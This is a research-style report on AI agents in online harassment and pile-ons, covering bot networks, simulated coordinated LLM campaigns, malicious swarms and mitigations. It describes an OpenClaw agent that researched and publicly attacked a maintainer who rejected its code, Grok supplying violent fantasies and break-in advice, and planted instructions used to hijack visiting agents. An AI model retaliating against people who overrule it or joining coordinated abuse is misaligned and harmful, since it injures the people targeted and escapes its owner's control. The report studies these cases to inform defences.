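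Yang and Menczer also found 1,205 posts that revealed they were written by a language model. Of these, 81.3% were refusals to write something harmful, so the operator had evidently asked for some negative or hateful content. The percentage can't be used to estimate how much, because a model is far more likely to refuse a request for abuse than a request for a positive post about Bitcoin. The model's training also helped the target in these cases, since the account published an apology instead of the insult the operator wanted. An operator using an unrestricted model would not have run into these refusals.

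Fox8 was only partly a network of agents in the sense used here. Yang and Menczer suspect that a fixed program decided how often each account posted, replied or retweeted, and that ChatGPT wrote only the text.

### Agents with a common goal

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether agents could take over the organising as well. They simulated a platform like Twitter with 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Ten were operators, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's politics and half opposed. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran every condition three times.

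In the first condition, the operators knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they held a private discussion every five rounds to review their results and suggest tactics, which a separate agent then combined into a shared strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
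| Operators' reposts that were of other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that were on other operators' posts | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what two operators reposted (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity in meaning between operators' posts (1 = same) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reposts by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

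The operators supported one another about as much when they knew who their teammates were as when they held discussions. One explained, "I want to retweet this because it has already gained engagement from several teammates." Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, a University of Southern California news release, adds that the results were consistent when the researchers expanded the simulation to 500 agents. The Web Conference, a leading venue for internet research, accepted the paper for 2026.

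It is less clear that the agents worked out how to coordinate by themselves. Orlando and colleagues say they gave no explicit guidelines for coordination in any condition, but in their appendix they describe the prompt listing the teammates as containing "explicit instructions for coordination". Those instructions may explain some of the difference between the first two conditions.

The first condition doesn't have this problem, and 82% of the operators' reposts there were already of one another's posts, compared with 18% if they had chosen among the other 49 agents at random. This may be because all ten were trying to spread a hashtag that at first appeared only in operators' posts, which made those the obvious posts to share. That is closer to ten agents responding in the same way than to teamwork, but the difference might not matter to someone organising a pile-on. Ten agents each instructed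 to criticise Ruth could likewise end up reposting one another's criticism without knowing that they had allies.

Better-organised operators received 59% more reposts from ordinary users but no more comments, and their audience was no more diverse. This is somewhat reassuring, because a pile-on consists largely of replies. However, the ordinary users were also language models, and the campaign promoted a candidate, whereas people might be more willing to comment on an accusation.

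The operators also stood out from ordinary users. Their posts were far more similar to one another (about 0.9 compared with 0.62), and their reposts were roughly three times as similar. Operators became easier to detect when they knew their teammates, because supporting each other left more of the traces that Pacheco and colleagues look for.

### Malicious swarms

In January 2026 *Science* published a much broader warning, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by 22 researchers from computer science, psychology and other fields (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. Under this definition, the agents also need little human supervision and can work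 across several platforms.

Their central argument is that a swarm can create a false consensus. A crowd's judgement is worth more than one person's only if its members reach their views independently. A swarm can post the same idea in many different communities, adapted to the language of each, and add likes to make it look popular. Readers then count one organiser's opinion as hundreds of separate ones, and may pass it on. In Ruth's case, a parent might dismiss one stranger's complaint about the books, but take it seriously after seeing it from three accounts, all run by the same program, that appear to belong to a teacher, a pensioner and a former pupil.

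Schroeder and colleagues devote one paragraph to harassment, in which they say that swarms could cheaply direct tailored abuse at politicians, journalists, academics, whistleblowers and others, using thousands of personas that adapt to the target's responses. The abuse would look spontaneous, and by the time investigators had distinguished it from real criticism, the target might already have withdrawn from public life. The last point is persuasive even if agents never become this sophisticated. Ruth's ordeal lasted sixteen hours, and an analysis a week later showing that half of her critics were programs would not have kept her at work the next day.

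Schroeder and colleagues cite no case of this in their paragraph on harassment, and they describe all the harms in that part of the article as conditional. The developments they treat as already under way include deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, and a pro-Russian network that copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. In an earlier version, a preprint with the same title, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) said that human operators would continue to steer swarms in the near term.

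Fox8 had two features of a swarm, lasting false identities and mutual support, but its program seems to have followed fixed rules. The agents in Orlando and colleagues' experiment adapted to feedback and needed no supervision, but only in a simulation. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to escape detectors that look for similar behaviour, but the simulated operators behaved more alike as they became better organised. A more skilled organiser might get different results, so this finding casts doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it.

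Friendly agents could in principle answer hostile ones, for instance by explaining what happened to Ruth's books. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides would be evenly matched, because platforms tend to reward outrage and anyone trying to help honestly can't use invented identities or play on people's fears. But they expect some public resistance to develop as people grow more sceptical of unverified posts and rely more on accountable news outlets. They also note that suspicion can hurt real people, because opponents can dismiss sincere posts as a bot's work.

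### Bot shares in outrage episodes

After many large outcries, someone publishes an estimate of how much of the outrage was automated. In August 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a new logo and withdrew it after heavy criticism. The analytics firm PeakMetrics estimated that bots wrote 44.5% of posts about the company on X on one early day of the controversy. Another firm, Cyabra, classified about 21% of the profiles in the discussion as fake. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because one is a share of posts and the other a share of accounts, and a few accounts can write many posts.

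Later that year, a firm called GUDEA analysed accusations that Taylor Swift had used Nazi symbolism in promoting an album. It reported that less than 4% of accounts had produced 28% of the conversation, but obsessive fans and critics can produce the same pattern without any automation.

All three firms sell analysis to clients who worry about this kind of episode, so a high estimate is good advertising for them. A company under attack can also find it convenient to believe that its critics aren't real people. None of the figures shows whether the accounts used language models.

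Academic researchers have no product to sell, but their estimates also vary widely. For the Catalan referendum, bots made up nearly one in three users in the 2018 study and about four in ten in the 2021 study. In the Black Lives Matter study, the bot share at the core of the network was 55% under the researchers' preferred setting and 42% under a stricter one. Their published counts also leave about 14,000 of the 92,078 users in neither the human nor the bot category. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), a study of a national referendum in Chile, applied strict criteria and found few bots, though it notes that the true number may be higher.

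Much of this variation comes from mistakes about ordinary people. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of humans. If 2% of the accounts criticising Ruth are bots, it will flag

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.6%

and most of the accounts it flags will be human. Yang and Menczer encountered this problem after fox8. They built a detector that separated the fox8 accounts from human ones fairly well when there were equal numbers of each. They then tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it labelled 41% of them as bots. When they inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Some people had scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

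Platforms should be able to do better, because they can see which accounts share devices, networks and payment details. But they also have an incentive to find fewer bots. One of the USC researchers told Ballon that aggressive detection could reduce the active user count a platform's business depends on.

Even an accurate bot share wouldn't show how much difference the bots made. In the earlier worked example, agents wrote 30% of the hostile posts, but 60% of the posts would not have existed without them, because they also provoked people into posting. Their share and their effect would have been equal only if nobody had responded to them. A published estimate can therefore greatly overstate the bots' share of posts and still understate their influence.

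### Producing messages and reaching people

A common objection to warnings about AI campaigns is that getting messages seen is harder than writing them. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts, had plenty of staff to write posts in 2016. Yet 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or voting, as Schroeder and colleagues themselves acknowledge. The fox8 accounts averaged 74 followers, about 14 of whom were other members of the network.

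Accounts that already get attention tend to attract more of it. *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders* (Pierri, 2025) describes research that found that around 800 verified accounts were responsible for 35% of the vaccine misinformation people reshared each day during the COVID-19 pandemic. An organiser who adds a thousand unknown accounts to such a network may hardly change what most people see.

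In their preprint, Schroeder and colleagues answered that human labour, clumsy messages and slow improvement had limited the Russian operation, and that language models remove these limits. Better-written messages might well persuade more people to share them. But the argument is mostly about producing messages, and making that easier doesn't by itself give an unknown account an audience. Orlando and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether such accounts would gain one, because its operators had an audience from the start. They made up a fifth of the population, and half of each user's feed came from randomly chosen accounts that the user didn't follow. Pierri notes that researchers still lack reliable ways to measure how AI-generated campaigns affect society.

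The objection is much weaker when the aim is to overwhelm one person. A campaign to drive out the librarian, Ruth, may need to reach only her and the head teacher, while one to change public opinion about school libraries needs a large audience. Every reply to Ruth appears in her notifications unless the platform filters it out, and someone at the school opens the emails. Being able to produce 3,000 plausible and different messages therefore matters a great deal.

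Reach matters again if the organiser wants real people to join in. In the branching model, cheap agents let an organiser add as many starting posts as they like, but k_HA, the number of hostile human posts that each agent post provokes, can't rise above zero unless people see what the agents write. Two hundred accounts with 74 followers each would reach fewer than 15,000 people, even with no overlap, while the single account that mocked Ruth had 60,000 followers. An organiser could fill her inbox with agents alone, but would probably still need someone with a large following to notice, or a ranking algorithm that treats the agents' activity as a sign of public interest, to draw in thousands of strangers.

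## Documented cases of agents attacking a named person

The best-documented attack by an AI agent on a named person involved only one agent and had no known organiser. Its target was Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code, and by early 2026 people using AI tools were sending them large numbers of poor proposals. Matplotlib therefore required the involvement of a person who could show that they understood any new code. Shambaugh's account begins with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts under that title on his personal blog, The Shamblog.

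### A rejected contribution

The agent, named MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, the same software as most agents on Moltbook. Its blog was unremarkable at first. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), dated 10 February, describes trying to speed up matplotlib by replacing a function in 52 places across 20 files. The automatic tests failed, and the post explains why. The agent then limited the change to three places where it judged the replacement safe, and measured a 36% cut in running time.

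Shambaugh closed the proposal. In his message, which DeepakNess reproduces in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, he pointed out that the contributor was an OpenClaw agent and that the task was meant for people. Shambaugh explains in his second post that the maintainers had set the task aside so that new programmers could practise on something small. About 30 minutes after he closed the proposal, the agent commented on it with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior".

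The blog post was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's full name in the title. It accused him of prejudice and said he had felt threatened, "lashed out" and tried to protect "his little fiefdom". It also called him a hypocrite because the project had accepted his own 25% improvement. According to Shambaugh, the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

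The agent described its method in a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). Under "Research the target", it listed the commands it had used to fetch Shambaugh's profile and past contributions. Under "Counterattack", it listed writing the post, publishing it and linking to it in a comment on the closed proposal. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and record future incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

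The agent didn't attack him again. It soon published an apology but left the accusation online. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the apology at a web address dated 11 February, the same date as the attack.

These posts meet most of the definition of moral outrage, though it is unclear whether the agent felt anything. It alleges discrimination, blames one person for it and asks readers whether they will let "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" decide who may contribute.

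### What the agent's instructions contained

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and published the agent's instructions. The Shamblog's fourth post reproduces them. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, check for replies on GitHub (the site where programmers share code) and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

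A separate file called SOUL.md defined the agent's personality. OpenClaw supplies a default version, which both the operator and the agent can edit. This agent's version described it as "a scientific programming God" with strong opinions. The file also included the lines "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Don't be an asshole", along with instructions to push back when necessary and to champion free speech.

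The file didn't mention revenge or contain any of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training, but the attack can be explained without them. The program gave the model a rejection to deal with, a personality that doesn't back down, a blog and a standing instruction to write about its work. The line telling the model not to be unpleasant may not have helped because the post presented the attack as a defence against discrimination.

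Nobody knows exactly who wrote the most combative lines. Some contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like a model's work. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" or "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. The operator also said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. If it picked up the lines there, its behaviour in February partly reflected what other agents, or people posing as agents, had written.

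The operator also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the attack, and the case can't show whether other agents running that model would have done the same.

### Did anyone direct it?

The evidence that the agent acted by itself is fairly good, but each part has a gap. In The Shamblog's third post, Shambaugh used GitHub's records to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up by hand, so a program was almost certainly running. But Shambaugh told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that the attack took only an hour or two of those 59. Somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

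The speed of the response doesn't rule out a human request either. Few people could research a stranger's contributions and write 1,100 words in half an hour, but anyone can ask a model to do it with a one-sentence prompt.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed that after the agent reported negative feedback, they told it only "you should act more professional". The operator is anonymous, had an obvious reason to play down their part and left the agent running for six days. Nobody has published logs of their messages to the agent. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

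Shambaugh's own estimate was a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He was therefore 95% sure that an agent wrote the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, published before the operator came forward, said there was no way of knowing. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page still says the agent "allegedly" published the post.

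Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack, because harassment has become easy either way. The distinction matters more for predicting how common such attacks will be. The number ordered by operators depends on how many people hold grudges, while the number that nobody ordered depends on how many agents have similar instructions and how often people obstruct them. Shambaugh called closing such proposals routine, so one attack among many rejections suggests that agents seldom react this way. Their targets would also vary, since each agent would attack whoever had rejected its work. A pile-on would require many agents to have a reason to attack the same person.

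### How people and other agents reacted

Shambaugh answered publicly the next day, and the story spread widely. Two discussions on the technology forum Hacker News received about 2,105 and 911 points, according to Longterm Wiki. His second post estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. Readers who started from his account or from the full exchange on GitHub were less likely to side with the agent.

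This is an impression rather than a count, and the people linking to the agent's blog may have already sympathised with it. People could also side with the agent without abusing Shambaugh. One reader told him that rejecting the code on performance grounds would have avoided the dispute. Still, the agent's version persuaded some people, even though very few of the facts supported it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, regardless of who had written it.

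The harm to Shambaugh seems to have been limited. In his first post, he called the attack an attempt to damage his reputation and said the appropriate response was "terror". A month later he told Weiss that he had never been fearful and did not consider the agent's post libellous. He was mainly concerned that other people would believe it and that the next target would be less prepared. He had recognised the author as an agent at once, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and had hours free to write a reply. His reply reached a large audience within a day, unlike Ruth Calder's explanation about the burst pipe, which hardly anyone saw.

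Some of the hostility targeted the agent. Readers of the third post reported that people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a code that makes Anthropic's Claude models stop responding, and one reader described many attempts to hijack visiting agents with planted instructions. The operator complained of "the mob". Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt, which may have spared the operator a pile-on.

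There is very little evidence of how other agents reacted. One, called Ember, wrote comments supporting Shambaugh, which its owner posted. The owner had required Ember to ask before acting in public. In the comment on Shambaugh's second post, Ember warned that an agent with permission to edit its own personality file could change in ways nobody intended. Ember ran on the same software as MJ Rathbun and took the opposite side, but a single agent doesn't show how most would behave.

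### Errors in later accounts

On 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that contained quotations Shambaugh had never written or spoken. In one, he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". According to Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, said he was ill and had tried to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an AI tool. When the tool failed, he said, he asked ChatGPT for help and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words.

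Ars Technica removed the article, and its *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted the fabrication two days later. Edwards lost his job. The invented quotations were not hostile, and the correction was quick by the standards of online accusations, but it depended on Shambaugh noticing the error and having readers who would pursue it.

Other accounts contain mistakes that nobody corrected so publicly:

- Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* states as fact that a coder "had his AI agent create an entire smear campaign", which the operator denies.
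- Weiss attributes the rule about human contributors to GitHub, although it was matplotlib's.
- TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal of the Ars Technica article to two days after publication, while 404 Media reports that it disappeared the same day.
- atoms.dev's *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026), on a software company's website, tells a different story altogether. In it, the blogger's own assistant, "Sham", reads his private notes and accuses him of plagiarism on his own blog.

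The last of these is the most worrying. It calls the plagiarism charges false, but nobody had made them, and they now appear in an article that links them to his blog.

AI-written summaries can also be accurate. *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, correctly states that an AI tool generated the quotations and that Ars Technica retracted the article.

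### What a search or hiring assistant might find

Shambaugh worried that if an employer one day asked ChatGPT about his job application, it would find the agent's post and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. A person who found the post would probably be puzzled and look further, but an assistant might summarise it in a sentence that gave the employer no reason to do so.

Longterm Wiki's indexing page *Gatekeeping in Open Source* shows how this could begin. It describes the agent's post as a study of gatekeeping "using Scott Shambaugh as a focal example". The summary was apparently based on little more than the title, since the page states that the content was unavailable. It doesn't call him prejudiced, but it omits that the author was an agent whose code he had just rejected. Elsewhere, the site links to the attack, Shambaugh's reply and the apology together, so the information an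 assistant found would depend on which page it fetched.

Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the case, and their safety filters often ended the conversation. He credited the AI companies' precautions. Two of his readers suggested instead that the chatbots had read stop codes people had left on the agent's pages. If so, the refusals don't show how a model would judge the accusation, and a chatbot that found it elsewhere might well repeat it.

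Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he suspected that this was why the reporter's tool had invented quotations. The agent's blog was evidently still open to them. An AI assistant could therefore read the accusation but not his answer, unless it found the answer in news coverage.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gives some support to his concern. The researchers gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. A page's relevance to the question strongly affected the models' answers, while signs of quality that matter to people, such as references and a neutral tone, had little effect. A post with Shambaugh's full name in its title would be highly relevant to a search for him. But the experiment used older models and concerned disputed facts, not people's characters.

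Search assistants have also produced accusations that no person had made. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as a child abuser and a fraudster, apparently because it confused him with defendants whose trials he had covered.

A direct test would give hiring assistants identical applications from fictional people and vary what the assistants find online about each applicant: nothing, an agent's accusation, or the accusation with a reply. The difference in their recommendations would measure the damage from the accusation, and the third group would show how much a reply reduces it.

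### A chatbot in the middle of the crowd

An agent can join a pile-on more directly if users can summon it into any thread. The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X when someone tags it. In July 2025, users asked it for violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a lawyer and policy researcher in Minnesota, and for advice on breaking into his home. Grok provided both, and Stancil threatened to sue.

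Many people directed this abuse, and only one AI system took part. xAI apologised for Grok's behaviour that week and blamed instructions, active for about 16 hours, to be engaging and reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, however unpleasant, when it should have refused. Agents on Chirper.ai also tended to match the tone of what they answered, but their targets were other agents.

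CBS News reported that after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, several Grok replies named the wrong person as the suspect before the authorities had identified anyone. A later Grok reply acknowledged the mistake, but the person's name and photograph were already circulating. A shared chatbot can give the same wrong name to everyone who asks, but its owner can also correct it for all of them at once, whereas only MJ Rathbun's operator could correct that agent.

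### An incomplete record

In November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still looking for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's first post, asked whether anyone was collecting cases, and expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common. His request suggests that even a specialist didn't know of a collection. It is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, since he was asking because he didn't know what cases existed.

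Attacks by agents are probably under-reported, since most targets can't tell whether an agent or a person is attacking them. Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky, because the agent's profile identified it as an agent and its writing didn't sound human. A hostile operator would hide both signs. Someone who received 300 fluent insults from invented people would probably assume they came from human trolls and might not report them at all.

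A reader commented on Shambaugh's fourth post that they had deleted a social media page after a stalker programmed 300 bots with their personal information to insult them. The reader added that the police were not equipped to deal with it. Nobody has verified the story, which is known only from this comment, and it is unclear from the comment whether the bots used language models. If the story is true, the incident was much closer to a pile-on than the attack on Shambaugh was.

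Some kinds of case also get more publicity than others. Shambaugh's story involved famous software, a novel culprit and a journalist's downfall, and he could explain the technology to reporters. A teenager insulted by a classmate's agents would probably get less attention. But some people have reasons to exaggerate what agents do. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News.

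## What could reduce the risk

In the documented cases, nobody tested a precaution against agents in a pile-on. The evidence comes from experiments on ordinary hostility, some with people and some with simulated users. The branching model can at least show where a precaution would do the most good. In the earlier example, agents raised the expected total from 5 hostile posts to 12.5. Three possible changes would reduce it as follows:

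| Change | Human posts | Agent posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 | 3.75 | 12.5 |
| People provoke agents half as much (k_AH from 0.3 to 0.15) | 6.4 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| Agents provoke people half as much (k_HA from 0.2 to 0.1) | 6.4 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| People provoke one another slightly less (k_HH from 0.8 to 0.7) | 4.7 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

Halving k_AH or k_HA prevents the same number of human posts, because the agents' effect on people depends on the product of the two, but halving k_AH prevents more agent posts. Reducing k_HH by only an eighth does more than either. The values are illustrative, but the model suggests that small changes in how people treat one another can matter more than large changes in the agents. However, people's behavior is harder to change than that of agents, which a company can retrain.

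### Agents that write less hostility

Developers can train models not to attack private individuals, and owners can give their agents the same instruction. Requiring an agent to get its owner's approval for each public post that judges a private individual would be more useful than banning insults, because it would also cover polite criticism.

The form of the rule probably matters as much as its content. MJ Rathbun's personality file already included an instruction not to be unpleasant, and on Moltbook general advice had little effect until it became a numbered step in the checklist. A program that can't publish without the owner's approval, like Ember's, should be more reliable than an instruction to be polite. But owners lose much of the convenience they wanted an agent for, and some will approve everything without reading it. A model that refuses to criticise any private individual also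 can't help a tenant warn others about a dishonest landlord.

Reminding agents after they write something toxic seems to have little effect. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, ran a social simulation with 30 agents on a model without the usual safety restrictions. For each run, they made a parallel copy in which a moderator sent a message to any agent that wrote something toxic, and the agent kept the message in its memory. Over five runs, a standard message changed total toxicity by between −6% and +5%. Messages tailored to the agent's personality did slightly better when the moderator was free to choose the tone, reducing toxicity by 0% to 11%. When the moderator had to be either kind or authoritative, tailored messages increased toxicity by 6% in one of the five runs.

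Banning agents after their second toxic post cut total toxicity by about half, but it also removed 45% of all content, and at least a quarter of the removed content was harmless. Because there was so much less content, the average remaining post was only about a tenth less toxic. The users were simulated, so these percentages are weak evidence of how people would respond to warnings or bans. They are better evidence about agents, and suggest that a reminder won't do much to restrain one that runs on an unrestricted model.

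Owners could also limit how much hostility an agent reads. In the same simulation, toxic posts tended to get toxic replies (a correlation of 0.39). When Fidone and colleagues grouped the five most toxic agents with the least toxic one, the agents generally became more toxic than they had been in the full group. A program could pass the model only a few of the angry replies to Ruth Calder, along with her own explanation. But those few replies may not show that 900 people have already made the agent's point, and they may leave out a correction somebody else has posted.

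These measures would mainly help with agents whose owners have no target in mind, since a hostile operator can avoid them all.

### Fewer messages at once

Random delays could spread out the replies when a thousand agents find the same screenshot within an hour. With delays of up to 24 hours, the person targeted would receive about 42 replies an hour instead of 1,000. The total would stay the same unless each agent checked the thread again before posting. An agent that first saw the screenshot at 11.20 would then usually find an explanation the person posted at noon. The delay would do little harm in a discussion of library books, but it would make an agent that warns people about floods useless. No published study appears to have tested such delays.

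A platform could limit the number of messages, as Ofcom recommends to prevent people from posting abuse en masse. A limit on each account would stop one troll from sending 500 messages, but not 3,000 accounts from sending one each. A limit on automated replies to any one person, such as 50 a day, would address that problem, provided the platform could tell which replies were automated.

X has gone further. According to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026), since 23 February 2026 a program using X's official software interface has been able to reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. Strangers' agents therefore can't use this interface to reply to Ruth. X made the change to reduce spam, and there seems to be no published measurement of its effect on harassment.

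Under the restriction, an agent can still write its own post about Ruth or quote hers. It can also operate the website through a browser, as a person would. X forbids this and threatens permanent suspension, but can only act on the cases it detects. The restriction also stops helpful agents, so a friend's agent can no longer post the explanation about the burst pipe under every copy of the screenshot.

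### Labels and identity checks

Labels on automated accounts might make people take agents' condemnation less seriously, which would lower k_HA. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the experiments on mixed groups of people and agents, where people were less willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI. Nobody has tested whether a label makes people less likely to join in when an agent condemns someone.

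Labeling AI agents depends on their owners' honesty. Someone who runs 200 agents posing as parents won't label them, and once most honest owners label theirs, readers may assume that any unlabeled account belongs to a person. Labels would be more useful against agents that nobody told to target Ruth, since their owners have less reason to hide that they are AI.

Identity checks are harder to evade, but they burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee exposing misconduct or a woman hiding from a violent former partner. Ellie Butt of Refuge, whom Ofcom quotes, said that survivors of abuse had stressed the need to stop perpetrators from setting up multiple anonymous accounts. Yet some of those survivors may need an anonymous account themselves.

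Someone could also pass an identity check and then hand the account to an agent, because the check establishes only who opened the account. Real names do not guarantee good behaviour either, since Nextdoor's members still write offensive posts under theirs. A platform could limit the burden by asking for proof of identity only when a new account tries to reply to a stranger who is already receiving an unusual number of replies. That would still exclude some legitimate critics when they most wanted to speak.

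### Hidden counts and filters

Hiding share counts might reduce outrage, because participants in experiments by Puryear and colleagues expressed more of it when a post looked more viral. But outrage could increase if reply counts were hidden too, because observers in Sawaoka and Monin's experiments felt sorry for an offender when they saw many people attacking. Together, the results suggest hiding share counts while keeping reply counts visible, though nobody seems to have tried this in a real pile-on. Both sets of experiments also tested people rather than AI agents.

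Filters protect the target more directly. Ofcom recommends letting users block or mute many accounts at once and report many posts together. These tools would make Ruth's evening more bearable, but everyone else, including the head teacher, could still see the posts. Muting everyone would also hide messages of support, and threats she might need to show the police.

A filter has to work quickly to help in a pile-on. In Grüning and Katsaros' first trial on Nextdoor, the filter hid a comment only after a user reported it, and it reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%. People had often read the comments before anyone reported them, and in about 2% of cases the filter took a week or more to act. The filter in the second trial scored posts as soon as they appeared, and achieved the 95% reduction. The response to Ruth's photograph peaked seven hours after she posted it, so only the faster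 filter would have helped her. It would still have let through most of the messages, because it detected rude language and her critics were mostly polite.

Automated filters also hide harmless replies. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model flagged 18.8% of the comments labeled non-toxic in the reference data, and its Sonnet model flagged 23.2%. Rewriting comments to avoid the word "you" reduced these figures to 15.8% and 19.2%. Replies to a target tend to contain the word, even kind ones such as "Are you all right?"

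People who want to be hostile can change their wording to evade filters. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of romance games, found that Weibo posts worded this way received 3.2 times more engagement. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with filters having held back the posts they recognised.

### Feeds that rank outrage lower

Platforms can also show inflammatory posts to fewer people without removing them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this in two field experiments, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, by reordering people's X feeds for ten days. Participants who saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents rated the opposing party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, according to Northeastern Global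 News. Those who saw more of these posts rated it about two points cooler. The researchers removed no posts, partly because of concerns about censorship.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test around the 2024 US presidential election. For six months, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either re-ranked their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds by one of five methods or left them unchanged. One method lowered posts that a classifier scored highly for insults, identity attacks or moral outrage, and raised those that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. It reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.042 standard deviations. Another method, which only raised the constructive posts, had no statistically significant effect, but the difference between the two methods was too small to be conclusive.

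The drawbacks were also small. Across all five methods, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences overall, but there was no detectable decline with the method that lowered outrage.

Both experiments measured feelings about political parties, not how people treated an individual, and a change of one or two points wouldn't stop many people from replying to Ruth. Ranking could help her more by showing the post that mocked her to fewer people. If half as many people saw it, it would draw about half as many direct replies, and the expected total would also halve.

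Showing posts in chronological order is less promising. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment on X in which switching between ranked and chronological feeds did not change hostility between parties. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a model fitted to real data predicted that a chronological feed would increase engagement in about a third of months.

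### Corrections and calming replies

A correction helps only if people see it. The November 2026 simulation in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* compared three ways of drawing attention to news posts, and its results may also apply to corrections. Moving posts to the top of the feed increased engagement most. With an unmodified feed, simulated users engaged with news an average of 0.03 times per round. This rose to 0.23 when two news posts were added and 0.36 when four were added. Average engagement was 0.35 when two posts were shown as if celebrities had posted them, and 1.62 when two were moved to the top of the feed.

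For Ruth, this suggests that one copy of her explanation at the top of the thread could do more than several further down. The size of the advantage is doubtful, because the agents processed all 40 posts in a feed at once and may have favoured whatever came first. The study tested only news, so it doesn't show what happens when a platform moves hostile posts.

Evidence from real users suggests that corrections can provoke outrage, which is a reason to word them carefully. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* compared replies before and after fact-checking notes appeared on 1,841 posts, and found that outrage increased, with a larger increase for political posts. A note saying "The books were mouldy after a burst pipe" might provoke less anger than one accusing somebody of lying about a librarian, though the study didn't compare wordings. *Community-based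 fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) suggests that corrections may not change the accuser's habits either.

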